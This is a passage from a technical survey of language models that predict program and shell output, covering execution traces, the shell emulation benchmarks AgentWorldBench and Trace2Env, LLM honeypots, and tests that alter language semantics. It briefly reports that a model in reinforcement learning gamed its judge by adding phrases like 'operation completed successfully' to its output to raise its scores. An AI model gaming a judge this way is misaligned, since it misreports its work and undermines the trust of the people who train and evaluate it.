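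A list of numbers causes less trouble because commas separate its elements. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also found that most of their models' CRUXEval errors involved either picking out a character by its position in a string or simple string operations. They too blamed tokenization for the first kind of error.

To make individual characters visible to CWM, Rahmani rewrote the programs it had got wrong so that they did the same thing in smaller steps, in some cases replacing a string operation with a loop over single characters. CWM's CRUXEval score rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, but its score on five nested string functions rose only from 25% to 28%. Because he rewrote only the failures, the scores could not fall, and any lucky second attempt counted as an improvement. The rewriting also covered only a few string operations. Tokenization is a plausible cause of many of these errors, but a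 firmer test would be to train the same model on single characters and check whether the errors disappear.

### Traces that run out of room

A full trace gets longer with every step the program takes. On CRUXEval, CWM used about 12 tokens for a typical state and 11 for a typical line. Rahmani's limit of about 8,000 tokens therefore allowed roughly 300 steps. The contest program described earlier, which runs its loop 1,002 times, would take about 4,000 steps and need about 100,000 tokens.

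Only 0.8% of the CRUXEval traces hit the limit, compared with 4.1% on HumanEval, where they made up nearly half of all failures. Typical cases were nested loops and loops over every character of a long string.

Some of these failures may be mistakes about Python's rules. One program contains this loop:

```
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

The program loops over `numbers[index:]`, a copy that doesn't grow, so it finishes and returns [−2, 4, −4]. Rahmani wrongly lists it as an endless loop over a growing list. CWM's trace ran until it hit the limit, and a larger limit wouldn't have helped. The model probably treated the loop as running over the growing list itself.

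### Losing the place in the program

Long programs cause another kind of error, even when every step is simple. Rahmani gave CWM programs that set five variables and then rearrange their values on every line. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve this problem in one pass at every length, but CWM didn't have to, because it wrote out all five values after each line. The programs had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 rearranging lines, and an answer counted as correct only if all five final values were right. CWM's accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 lines.

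Errors build up over a long trace, so a small rate of miscalculation could have explained this. Rahmani read the traces and found a different cause. His illustration uses three variables, renamed here:

```
x, y, z = 6, 6, 8
x, y, z = y, z, x
x, y, z = y, x, z
```

The model copied the second line correctly and wrote the right values, 6, 8 and 6. For the third line it wrote `x, y, z = z, x, y`, which isn't in the program. It then gave the values that this wrong line would produce, 6, 6 and 8.

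He then repeated the test with a form of teacher forcing. At each step he supplied the correct line, and the model had to write only the values. CWM now got 90% of the 128-line programs right. If errors were independent, it would have gotten about 99.92% of the steps right. So in this test, CWM failed mostly because it lost its place in the program, and it seldom miscalculated the state.

These programs may make it unusually easy for a model to lose its place. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five values, so a long program repeats many lines. If the lines are chosen at random, about 6% of the lines in an 8-line program have a duplicate elsewhere, versus about 65% in a 128-line program. CWM's traces contain no line numbers, so a model that finds its place by searching for the line it has just copied could easily continue from a duplicate instead. Rahmani didn't test this explanation, but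 adding line numbers to the traces would be a simple test.

On ordinary functions, the two kinds of error are more evenly balanced. CWM predicted lines and states about equally accurately on CRUXEval, and Beck and colleagues found that their models predicted lines more reliably than values. A short function has few lines, and they usually look different from one another.

### What models can learn without the recorded states

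CWM can apply a line of Python to a set of values very reliably, but its training data included the correct values after each line, millions of times. We therefore can't infer from its success whether it would have learned to do this from web text, where those values are mostly missing.

Beck and colleagues trained a small model (1.8 billion parameters) from scratch on only debugger traces and the code they came from. When the prompt named the return line, the model predicted 57.7% of CRUXEval's outputs in one jump. The result shows how much a model can learn from recorded states, but not what models learn from web text, since this one never saw any.

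The version of Llama that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained only on final outputs comes closer to learning from web text. It scored 49.3%, about 30 points below the versions trained on full traces. However, those versions also wrote out the steps before answering, so the gap combines the effects of better training data and more computation before the answer.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, varied how much of the state the training text shows. They devised the rearrangement programs that Rahmani later used, and wrote them as interactive Python sessions in which a print command occasionally reveals part of the state. These sessions look much more like those on web pages than CWM's traces do. They trained Qwen3 0.6B, a small transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped only two values, the model got worse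 as the print commands became rarer. When each command could rearrange all five values, it failed unless a print followed every command.

A recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, learned the full task from sessions that printed as rarely as once every eight commands. It also handled longer sessions than any it had trained on. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same 15,000 sessions, did not. So the sessions contained enough information to learn the rule, but whether a model learned it depended on its design.

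Siems and colleagues point out that real sessions are also harder because they don't show everything that happens. Suppose a program swaps `a` and `b` only if a random number is below 0.5. Until something prints `a`, a good predictor has to keep both possibilities open, and it should then rule one out. Their successful network never had to do this in the rearrangement sessions, which showed every command. They show mathematically that networks of its type can struggle when commands have uncertain effects.

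These experiments used models with well under a billion parameters on a task that is especially hard for transformers. Most published code sessions are shorter and need fewer updates between printed values. A large transformer has more layers for those updates and far more sessions to learn from, so it could still learn the rules for common commands from web text alone, even though the small models failed.

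## Emulating a Unix shell session

A shell session hides more of its state than a Python session does. Commands that change files usually print nothing when they succeed, so the transcript shows the command but not its effect. The session below writes a file, reads it, deletes it and tries to read it again.

```
$ echo "draft" > report.txt
$ cat report.txt
draft
$ rm report.txt
$ cat report.txt
cat: report.txt: No such file or directory
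```

The two `cat` commands are identical but need different replies. A model that copied its last reply to the same command would print "draft". *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why rereading old output isn't enough. The output doesn't show that the file is gone, so the model has to infer it from the `rm` command.

A model has no disk to check, so at every turn it has to work out the current state of the file system from the transcript. Often the last command that named a file is enough to determine that file's state. But some commands change files without naming them. `rm *.txt` deletes every file whose name ends in .txt, and `mv drafts old` changes the location of everything in the `drafts` folder. After a `cd` command, which changes the working directory, the same name can refer to a different file. In these cases, the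 model has to combine several earlier commands to work out the state of a single file.

Even less of the work is visible when commands are joined by a pipe, written `|`, which sends one command's output straight into the next. For example, `seq 7 22 | grep 1` generates the numbers from 7 to 22 but displays only those that contain a 1.

### Neal's session with ChatGPT

Some readers of Degrave's demonstration doubted it was real. On December 4, 2022, the statistician Radford Neal tried it himself, typing more than 80 commands into ChatGPT. His transcript is useful because he chose many commands whose output anyone can check.

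ChatGPT's best replies involved a one-line C program that prints "ho ho". Neal passed its source code through `tr h g`, which replaces every h with a g, then compiled and ran the result. ChatGPT printed "go go". He put this version in one folder and a version with capital H's in another, and ChatGPT didn't mix them up. After he moved the "go go" program, running it from the old path gave a "No such file" error, and running it from the new path still printed "go go". ChatGPT is unlikely to have seen this sequence before, so it must have applied something like the rules for `tr` and `mv`.

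Even here, a real machine would probably have produced different output. The usual C compiler would have printed warnings because the program leaves out some declarations. Bash doesn't normally look for programs in the working directory, so it would have rejected `a.out` without `./` in front. ChatGPT printed neither the warnings nor the error, much as the model in LangChain's replay ignored an unclosed quotation mark.

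Neal's session also contains many mistakes. These are some of the clearest:

| What the command should do | Correct output | ChatGPT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Count the lines, words and bytes in a file containing "hi there" | 1, 2, 9 | 1, 2, 10 |
| Print two files, one after the other | "hi there", "5+7" | The same pair three times |
| List the numbers from 7 to 22 that contain a 1 | 10 to 19, then 21 | 11, 17, 21 |
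| Sort the single line "a x b i" | The same line | a, b, i and x on separate lines |
| Run a short loop | 6, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Print four one-letter files in a given order, two of them twice | A, A, T, X, H, H | AA, CT, B, HD, HD |

The byte count should be 9 because "hi there" has eight characters and `echo` adds a newline. Counting characters is hard for a language model because tokens hide them. A wrong rule for newlines doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's errors, because some counts were too high and others too low. In later file listings, it gave "hi" a size of 2 and "howdy" a size of 5, leaving out the newline each time. It gave the correct count of 6 for the output "Ho Ho".

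The three copies of "hi there" and "5+7" probably came from an earlier command, in which Neal printed the first file three times. ChatGPT seems to have copied the repetition along with the format.

The limit on how much a model can compute in one pass doesn't explain the short list from `grep`, because after printing 11, ChatGPT only had to find the next number that contains a 1. It may have been producing a plausible sample of such numbers without testing each one. When Neal asked for the same list starting from 1, ChatGPT printed 1, 11 and 21, which are the numbers that end in 1.

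In the sorting example, ChatGPT treated the four letters as four lines. Examples of `sort` usually show a column of sorted items, so ChatGPT seems to have imitated a typical output.

The loop, with the variables renamed and the test shortened, was:

```
n=6; k=1
while [ $n -gt 2 ]; do
  [ $k -ne 0 ] && echo $n
  n=$((n-1)); k=$((k-1))
done
```

The loop prints n on each pass unless k is 0, then lowers both by 1. On the second pass, k is 0 and n is 5, so the shell skips 5. ChatGPT skipped 6, which would have been right if k had started at 0. When Neal started the loop from 7, ChatGPT skipped 7 and printed 6, 5, 4, 3. ChatGPT inferred that the loop skips one value but got the wrong one both times, so the error probably wasn't random.

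### Mistakes that later replies preserve

In the last row of the table, files named a, b, c and d contained A, X, T and H. ChatGPT first printed the contents correctly in sorted order. When Neal then asked for the files in the order a, a, c, b, d, d, ChatGPT mixed the files' names with their contents and sorted the wrong output, giving AA, B, CT, HD, HD. When he repeated the original command, it again gave A, H, T, X.

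So ChatGPT could still get the contents of the files from the commands that wrote them. But the transcript now also contained its wrong reply, which conflicted with those commands, and its answer depended on which one it used. A real shell would have read the files again each time.

Something similar happened when Neal copied the first 15 bytes of a C program into a new file and added an ending. The new program should have printed "veeeeely", but ChatGPT printed "go veeeeely". The word "go" came from an old version of the original file, where it lay beyond the 15th byte. By then, the original file said "Ho Ho". When Neal displayed the new file, ChatGPT included "go" in the source code, so checking only whether the program matched its output would have revealed no error.

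ChatGPT also lost track of files. A listing of the folder left out the first two files Neal had made there. ChatGPT could take in only a few thousand tokens at the time, so the lines that created them may no longer have been in its input. The next listing also left out a, b, c and d, which Neal had used ten commands earlier. The limit can't explain every omission, because the listing after that left out the subfolders xaa, xbb and xcc, which ChatGPT had shown two commands before.

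In its calendar for 1926, ChatGPT gave every month the right number of days but started only 8 of the 12 on the right weekday. For example, it started March on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, but started April correctly. If it had been counting forward from one month to the next, the mistake in March would have carried over to April. The years 2010 and 2021 have the same calendar as 1926, so ChatGPT may have been recalling a familiar calendar imperfectly.

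### Which outputs have a right answer

Some of these outputs follow from the transcript. Others depend on a machine ChatGPT had no access to, or are arbitrary values that would differ between two runs on the same machine. A fair test has to treat these kinds of output differently. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao et al., 2026) describes such a test, AgentWorldBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in June 2026.

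| Kind of output | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the transcript | The contents of a file the user wrote | An exact match with the real output |
| Depends on the unseen machine | The version of an installed compiler | The right format and a plausible value |
| Arbitrary | A process number, which Linux gives each running program | A valid format and a value in the normal range |

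If the real machine gave a process the number 18204, for example, a model that prints 42731 loses nothing.

A detail that a model invents can limit what it can consistently say later. Neal asked ChatGPT to list the programs in a folder, and any plausible list would have been acceptable. ChatGPT printed 56 names. When he later piped the same listing into `wc`, ChatGPT should have counted 56 lines, but it gave 179. It also gave 1,378 words. The word count should have been 56 too, because `ls` puts each name on its own line in a pipe and none of the names contained a space. AgentWorldBench penalises contradictions of this kind.

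Some values are practically impossible to compute but must still follow a rule. A model can't easily compute the SHA-256 hash of a file, but identical files must have identical hashes, and Zuo and colleagues found that their model followed this rule. When a command used a seeded random number generator, the model identified the numbers as ones it couldn't calculate and gave output in the right format.

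### Scores on AgentWorldBench

The benchmark's terminal questions come from sessions in which Claude models worked on real machines. Each question gives a model the true transcript up to some point, plus the next keystrokes, and the model must predict what appears on the screen. This is a form of teacher forcing, so a model's mistakes can't build up as ChatGPT's did in Neal's session.

GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real output and marks it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency with earlier turns, realism and quality (mainly completeness). The benchmark converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 corresponds to a mark of 3, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of the predictions were correct.

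The team also wrote programs to check some predictions automatically, with results reported as percentages. One set checks whether the model reports an error when a command should fail. Another checks whether its reply reflects an earlier event in the session, such as a change to a file.

| Model | Judged terminal score (0–100) | Errors reproduced | Earlier state respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | not reported | not reported |
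| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.7 | 77.7% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.3 | 65.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 88.7% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5 | 77.0% | 50.0% |

Qwen3.5-397B is the model from which the team made Qwen-AgentWorld-397B. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

The automatic checks show more clearly than the judged scores that the models' main weakness is staying consistent with earlier state. Every model in the table with results for both checks was much better at reproducing errors. Part of this gap may come from the checks themselves, because any suitable error passes the error check, while the state check often requires specific content. Even so, the best models were wrong on nearly half of the questions that depended on earlier state.

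The judged scores are harder to interpret. The team tried three judges, which ranked the models in nearly the same order. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, so the low marks it gave partly reflect the choice of judge. All three gave their lowest marks for factuality.

Current models can do some things that ChatGPT could not in 2022. In one session, Qwen-AgentWorld had to predict the size in bytes of a file whose contents it had seen several turns earlier. It counted the characters one at a time in its written reasoning, including the newlines, and got the right answer, 53. ChatGPT had to answer Neal's similar question immediately.

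In another example, a command fetched data from a local server and passed it to a Python tool for formatting. The model inferred that the server had never started because Node.js, the program needed to run it, was missing. It also predicted the specific error the Python tool gives when it receives no input. The cause and the error were six steps apart, and no single earlier line contained the answer.

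### Which skills improve first in training

Like Meta's team with CWM, the Qwen team deliberately trained its models to emulate environments. The training data included more than 10 million recorded sessions in seven kinds of environment, such as terminals, web search and Android phones. The team first trained the models to predict each of the environment's replies directly, then to reason before predicting. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, 90% of the reward came from a judge's scores and 10% from automatic checks.

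A judge can reward output that no shell would print. During training, one model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its emulated output because they raised its score. The automatic checks helped stop this because such phrases couldn't make a wrong result pass.

The team tracked the smaller of its two models, with 35 billion parameters, through 440 steps of reinforcement learning. Format made 90% of its total improvement within about 90 steps, while consistency took about 250 to do the same. Consistency improved more overall, from 2.81 to 3.10 on the five-point scale.

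We would expect this if format consists mostly of surface regularities. Nearly every terminal session contains a prompt in the same style, so nearly every session helps the model learn it. Far fewer sessions contain output that depends on a file deleted ten commands earlier. A model can therefore learn to produce convincing transcripts well before it can track the state they describe.

But the judge's categories don't separate form from state very well. Quality, which includes whether the output contains everything important, improved as quickly as format. Realism took as long as consistency, even though it includes style. The speeds also don't show how good the model was at each skill when this stage began.

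In another experiment, the team took a model of the same size that had no training in emulation and gave it reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone. Its scores rose in three other domains as well.

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering tools | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Other software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The team concluded that the model had learned general facts about how environments respond to actions and how changes carry over between turns. This is plausible for software engineering, which also involves files and commands. It is a poor explanation for web search, where the score rose almost as much as for terminals, because knowing that `rm` deletes a file doesn't help a model predict what a search engine will return.

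The gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten steps, which suggests a simpler explanation. The model may first have learned what all four tasks share, such as giving only the environment's reply and matching its usual length and style. If so, much of the transfer came from surface form. The automatic checks for earlier state would test the team's explanation better, but it reported only the judged scores for this experiment.

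### Shell honeypots

Security researchers had an early practical reason to emulate shells. A honeypot is a decoy computer that lets attackers in so that defenders can watch what they do. Running the attackers' commands on a real machine is risky, because the attackers might break out of it or use it to attack others. Cowrie, a widely used honeypot, avoids this risk by using handwritten rules and a fake set of files, but it can't respond properly to commands its developers didn't anticipate.

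*Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (Ragsdale and Boppana, 2026) describes several honeypots that use language models. One, shelLM, takes the session so far into account when it generates replies. Another, MANTIS, combines a 3-billion-parameter model with separate software that tracks files and past commands.

A honeypot may fool many visitors and still emulate a shell poorly. A person looking around an unfamiliar machine can't know which files should be there, so most plausible listings will pass. But someone who suspects a honeypot can type commands whose correct outputs follow from the transcript. The command `seq 7 22 | grep 1` would have been enough to expose the ChatGPT of 2022.

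### Small models trained on recorded commands

In *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) trained much smaller models for this purpose. They ran automatically generated commands on small virtual machines, restoring the original state after each command. They recorded each command's visible output, whether it succeeded, and any changes to files or settings. The training data therefore includes effects that a command doesn't print, just as execution traces include the values of Python variables.

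They then trained a model with 220 million parameters to predict these results and tested it on 357 commands from the logs of real honeypots. The last two columns give similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Whole result right | Visible output | Hidden changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 16.5% | 0.345 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given a description of the machine | 24.7% | 0.593 | 0.570 |
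| Small model, trained on random arguments | 33.3% | 0.605 | 0.383 |
| Small model, trained on valid arguments | 45.7% | 0.735 | 0.578 |

Many commands with random arguments (the options and file names that follow a command) just produce error messages, so the model learns less from them.

The best small model was far ahead of GPT-4.1 mini on visible output but almost level with it on hidden changes. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 commands raised the share of completely correct results from 35.3% to 45.7%, but the score for hidden changes stayed at about 0.58.

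Choosing better examples helped more. In `uname -a -s -r`, the last two options make no difference because `-a` already prints everything they would, so a model can't learn what they do from this example. The researchers removed examples in which much of the command was redundant like this, and the score for hidden changes rose to 0.631.

Some of the mistakes in Neal's session would not lower these scores. Before comparing two outputs, the researchers replaced each number with a marker so that harmless differences, such as different process numbers, would be ignored, but this means a byte count of 10 instead of 9 would also be marked correct. AgentWorldBench avoids this problem by identifying which numbers follow from the transcript.

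The small models also had an advantage over ChatGPT. The researchers trained and tested each one on the same machine, so it could memorise that machine's files and settings, which a general model could only guess.

Ragsdale and Boppana (2026) separated the fixed wording of an output from the parts that vary. They compared 18.7 million recorded outputs from many machines and made templates from the text that similar commands always print. If a command prints `size=128`, for example, the template contains `size=` and the model fills in only the number. A second model chooses which template to use.

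The researchers tested five models with between 60 million and 600 million parameters on 1,000 commands. Using templates raised the average similarity to the real output from 0.789 to 0.808. If the system had always used the template that covered most of the true output, the average similarity would have been 0.824.

The gains were largest when the output was mostly fixed text. When it was entirely fixed, models that wrote it from scratch scored only 0.799, so they hadn't fully learned even the standard wording. The best template raised the score to 0.998. But the templates couldn't help with the text in the gaps. Its similarity to the real text was 0.860 when the gaps totalled at most 16 characters and 0.510 when they totalled more than 256. Long gaps probably contain more details of the particular machine, and they give a model more chances to go wrong.

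Neither project tested whole sessions. In the first, a model predicted what a command would change, but no later command depended on the prediction. Both projects therefore measure how well a model predicts single commands. They don't show whether its later output would reflect that `rm` had deleted a file.

### Keeping the state outside the model

The errors in Neal's session suggest an obvious remedy, which is to give the model somewhere to write down the state. Long and colleagues built a system that does this, called Trace2Env. It keeps three kinds of information apart:

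- a "worldbook" of how the environment behaves, which a model compiles in advance from recorded sessions
- a record of what is currently true in this session
- a log of the session's earlier commands and replies

When a command arrives, the model can look things up in all three, then propose a reply and a list of changes to the record. Ordinary software checks that the changes are allowed and saves them. For `rm report.txt`, the model would propose an empty reply and removing the file from the record. When `cat report.txt` arrives later, the model can check the record to see that the file is gone instead of inferring it again.

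In one test case, an AI agent installed a package early in a session and later asked for another, pandas. The correct output listed pandas and only two of the packages it needs, because the first installation had already added the others. Given only the transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol listed just pandas. With Trace2Env, which gave it a record of the installed packages and an example from another session, the same model listed all three.

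The researchers tested the system on AgentWorldBench's terminal questions, using a worldbook made from 20 recorded sessions. The table shows some of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. For the middle row, the model had the same software for looking things up but no worldbook or record of the state.

| Method | Format | Factuality | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 66.2 | 41.7 | 65.2 | 55.8 |
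| Software without worldbook or state record | 76.0 | 44.8 | 65.2 | 60.1 |
| Full Trace2Env | 80.7 | 50.5 | 71.0 | 65.4 |

Format improved most. For instance, the worldbook showed the model that bash puts a `>` in front of each continued line of a multi-line command. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 60.7 from the transcript alone and 64.1 with the full system.

Removing the record of the state while keeping the rest lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 0.97 points, with a standard error of 0.78, so the true effect could be zero. The record can add little in this test because every question comes with the full and correct transcript, from which the model can work out the state itself. It should matter more in a session like Neal's, where the model's own mistakes become part of the transcript, or in one too long for the model to read.

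Long and colleagues tested longer interactions in text games, which have simpler states than a computer. An AI agent played while the model emulated the game's replies, and the researchers then entered the same commands into the real game. In ALFWorld, a game about household tasks, the agent completed 97% of the tasks when the model had only a prompt, but 3% of those runs worked in the real game. With Trace2Env, the figures were 88% and 85%.

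In one of the failed runs, the agent typed a command to `put` a tissue box on a table. The real game doesn't accept that command and replied that nothing happened. The prompted model reported success, then treated the box as on the table for the rest of the game. It tracked the state consistently from a false starting point, as ChatGPT did when it put the word "go" into Neal's source code. Trace2Env rejected the command and later showed the agent a help menu with the right one, `move`. The original mistake came from not knowing the game's rules, so a record of the box's position would not have prevented it. The researchers didn't test the worldbook and the state record separately in these games, so the improvement may have come mostly from the worldbook.

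## Tests that change the rules of the language

In the text game, the prompted model applied the wrong rules because nobody had told it the right ones. In a test with altered semantics, researchers deliberately change the rules for what code does and state the new rules in the prompt. A model that predicts output by following rules should be able to follow the new ones, while a model that recalls what usually comes after such code should give the familiar answer.

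```
colors = ["red", "green", "blue"]
print(colors[1])
```

Python counts positions in a list from 0, so this prints "green". If the prompt changes the rule so that positions start at 1, the right answer becomes "red", and a model that still prints "green" has probably used the old rule. The tester knows in advance which wrong answer the old rule would give, so this error is easier to distinguish from others. `print(len(colors))` would be useless for this test because it gives 3 under both rules.

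### Counting from 1

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made this change to a whole language. They told models about ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that indexing starts at 1, and asked what programs from HumanEval would output. They removed each program's description and renamed every function `function`, because the original names and descriptions no longer matched what the programs did. They used only the 113 of 969 test cases whose outputs differed under the two rules. They also asked for simple lookups, such as `"qrstu"[4]`, to check that the models had understood the change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step.

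| Model | Programs in Python | Programs in ThonPy | Simple lookups in ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 10.6 | 25.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 36.3 | 6.2 | 37.3 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude mostly failed even the simple lookups, so their scores on whole programs add little information. GPT-4 usually applied the new rule to a single lookup, but its number of correct answers on whole programs fell by two thirds.

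A small rate of slips could produce the same result as an inability to use a rule the model understands. If GPT-4 got each lookup right 90.9% of the time, independently, it would also lose about two thirds of its correct answers on programs with eleven lookups. A short loop over a list can easily make that many. A model also can't use a program's apparent purpose as a hint, because a function written to sort a list may no longer sort it when positions start at 1.

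Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10. Its accuracy was 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, which programmers use, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9, which hardly anyone uses. If GPT-4 had applied one general method for addition, its accuracy should not have depended on how common the base is. But after 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, so it could do most of these sums when given more than the instruction alone.

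### Swapped names

Python lets a program change the meaning of its own built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this to test models without inventing a language:

```
len, print = print, len

def show_size(items):
    len(print(items))
```

The first line swaps the names `print` and `len`. After that, `print` returns a length and `len` displays its argument, so the last line is correct even though it looks odd. The usual `print(len(items))` would be wrong.

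The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a line like this before each one. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to the correct function body and to the original body, which ignored the swap. Every model tested gave the original, incorrect body a higher probability every time. In two families of models, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, this preference was generally stronger in larger models. Models trained mostly on code showed no clear trend with size, and each family had only a few sizes to compare.

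Chat models saw both versions and had to pick the correct one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time and two Claude models 10–18%, while random guessing would have scored 50%.

Almost nobody swaps `len` and `print`, so a model trained to predict web text can ignore the possibility with almost no increase in log loss, and a larger model may have learned the usual pattern more firmly. But the models did get Python wrong. A real interpreter applies the swap in the first line, and a procedure that looked up what each name currently refers to would have handled it without a special rule.

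Both tests used models from 2023 or earlier. Researchers have mostly given newer models a similar but harder test, in which the prompt defines an entire language.

### A small language with formal rules

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark built around a small language based on C. The language, C\*, has whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-statements and while loops. The prompt gives its grammar and a numbered list of formal rules for running it. For example, one rule replaces a `+` expression with its sum when both sides are numbers. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, a fine-grained one that breaks execution into very small steps and a coarser one called K. Most models could match the rules to English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read both notations.

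The researchers also made two nonstandard versions of the language. One swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracts and `-` adds. It also swaps `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". The other version replaces the symbols and keywords with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen.

```
x = 8;
y = 2;
z = ((x * y) - 1);
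```

Normally, z is 15. With the swapped symbols, the last line divides 8 by 2 and adds 1, so z is 5. A model that applies only the change to `*` gets 3, and one that applies only the change to `-` gets 17.

In the simplest of the benchmark's three tasks, the model gives the final value of every variable. The table shows the percentage correct on 162 short programs written by people, with the rules given in K notation.

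| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to write out steps | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

(All but Llama are reasoning models.)

For every model except Gemini, familiar symbols with new meanings were harder than symbols with no familiar meaning. Llama got more than half of the programs right when it had to learn every operator from the prompt, so it could apply stated rules. But it failed almost completely when those rules contradicted the usual meanings of `+` and `<`. This comparison is the benchmark's best evidence that many of the errors come from habit rather than an inability to follow rules.

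Small changes to the prompt can determine whether a model follows the stated rules or the usual meanings of the symbols. When Thimmaiah and colleagues stated the same swapped rules in the fine-grained notation, QwQ's score fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini's rose from 41% to 63%. A tester who used only the fine-grained notation would have concluded that QwQ can't override the usual meaning of `+`.

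Gemini 2.5 Pro barely slipped in either notation, but it did on harder programs. The researchers had a language model translate contest solutions into C\*, and generated other programs automatically by fuzzing. Gemini's scores, again in the K notation, were:

| Programs | Typical length | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 lines | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
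| Translated | 106 lines | 91 | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Generated by fuzzing | 794 lines | 73 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

The generated programs are much longer than the translated ones and have more deeply nested loops and if-statements, but a typical run takes about the same number of steps (190 versus 180). The number of steps therefore can't explain why Gemini's score with swapped symbols fell from 85% to 26%. A model is probably more likely to misapply the rules when they are far away in a long prompt and the code has no recognizable purpose. These errors could still be rare. If Gemini had misapplied a swapped symbol in only one step in 200, and had otherwise been as accurate as with the standard rules, its score would have fallen by about this much.

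Giving models the standard rules helped most reasoning models on the short programs. Gemini gained 7 points and DeepSeek-Qwen gained 9. Models that answered without reasoning generally did worse with the rules, and Qwen2.5 32B fell from 50% to 29%. On the 165 generated programs, the rules didn't help even the best models. Gemini lost 4 points, GPT-5 mini lost 6, and QwQ stayed at 16%, though losses of this size could be due to chance. The standard rules add little to what a model has already learned from C, and they lengthen a prompt that is already thousands of tokens long.

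In the second task, the model lists, in order, the rules that apply to programs that change no variable until their last step. Gemini got at least 90% right in every version of the language. With the K notation, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 65% when the symbols were swapped, so it sometimes chose the wrong rule even when it had no changing values to track.

In the third task, the model must write the full execution trace, with every rule and every state. Only four models got any trace completely right. GPT-5 mini, which predicted 99–100% of final states under the standard rules, wrote only 17–20% of the traces correctly. Gemini, the best model on this task, got 25% right in the K notation with every version of the language, and 32–35% in the other notation. Changing the rules made little or no difference to its scores, so they must be low because it is hard to write a long trace in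 a formal notation without a mistake.

### Judging whether a program runs

The trace results don't show whether models fail to apply the rules or only fail to write everything down. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these failures with a task called PrEx. The model gets the same rules and programs, but it only has to predict whether each program runs successfully or stops with an error. If the program stops with an error, the model must also give the number of the rule that defines the error.

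The researchers started with 491 working programs and made five broken copies of each. Each copy has one kind of error:

- a `break` outside any loop
- a `continue` outside any loop
- a division by zero
- a remainder after division by zero
- a variable that the program never declared

A model that always answered "it runs" would therefore score about 17%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the short human-written programs, with the rules given in K notation. The researchers tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are far from the best available.

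| Model | Standard rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, reasoning | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, written steps | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written steps | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct answer | 70 | 57 | 39 |

Under the standard rules, DeepSeek-Qwen judged 99% of these cases correctly, though it never wrote a fully correct trace in the earlier benchmark. The difficulty of writing out a trace therefore clearly explains much of its earlier failure. However, a model that knows C could recognize all five errors without the rules and use the prompt only to find the rule's number. Finding the number sometimes caused mistakes too. In a five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly identified a remainder operation with a zero divisor but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, which counted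 as wrong.

Marinov and colleagues found that new symbols generally lowered scores more than swapped ones, the opposite of the earlier result. The design of the task probably explains this. The swap doesn't affect `break`, `continue`, declarations or the remainder symbol `%`. Of the five errors, it changes only division, which is now written as `*`. A model that ignored the swapped rules would miss those divisions by zero but could still get the other five of the six kinds of program right, or 83%. The best models scored 77–81% on short programs. The researchers also report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap. These scores are therefore what we would expect from models that ignored the change, and they don't show that the models came close to following it.

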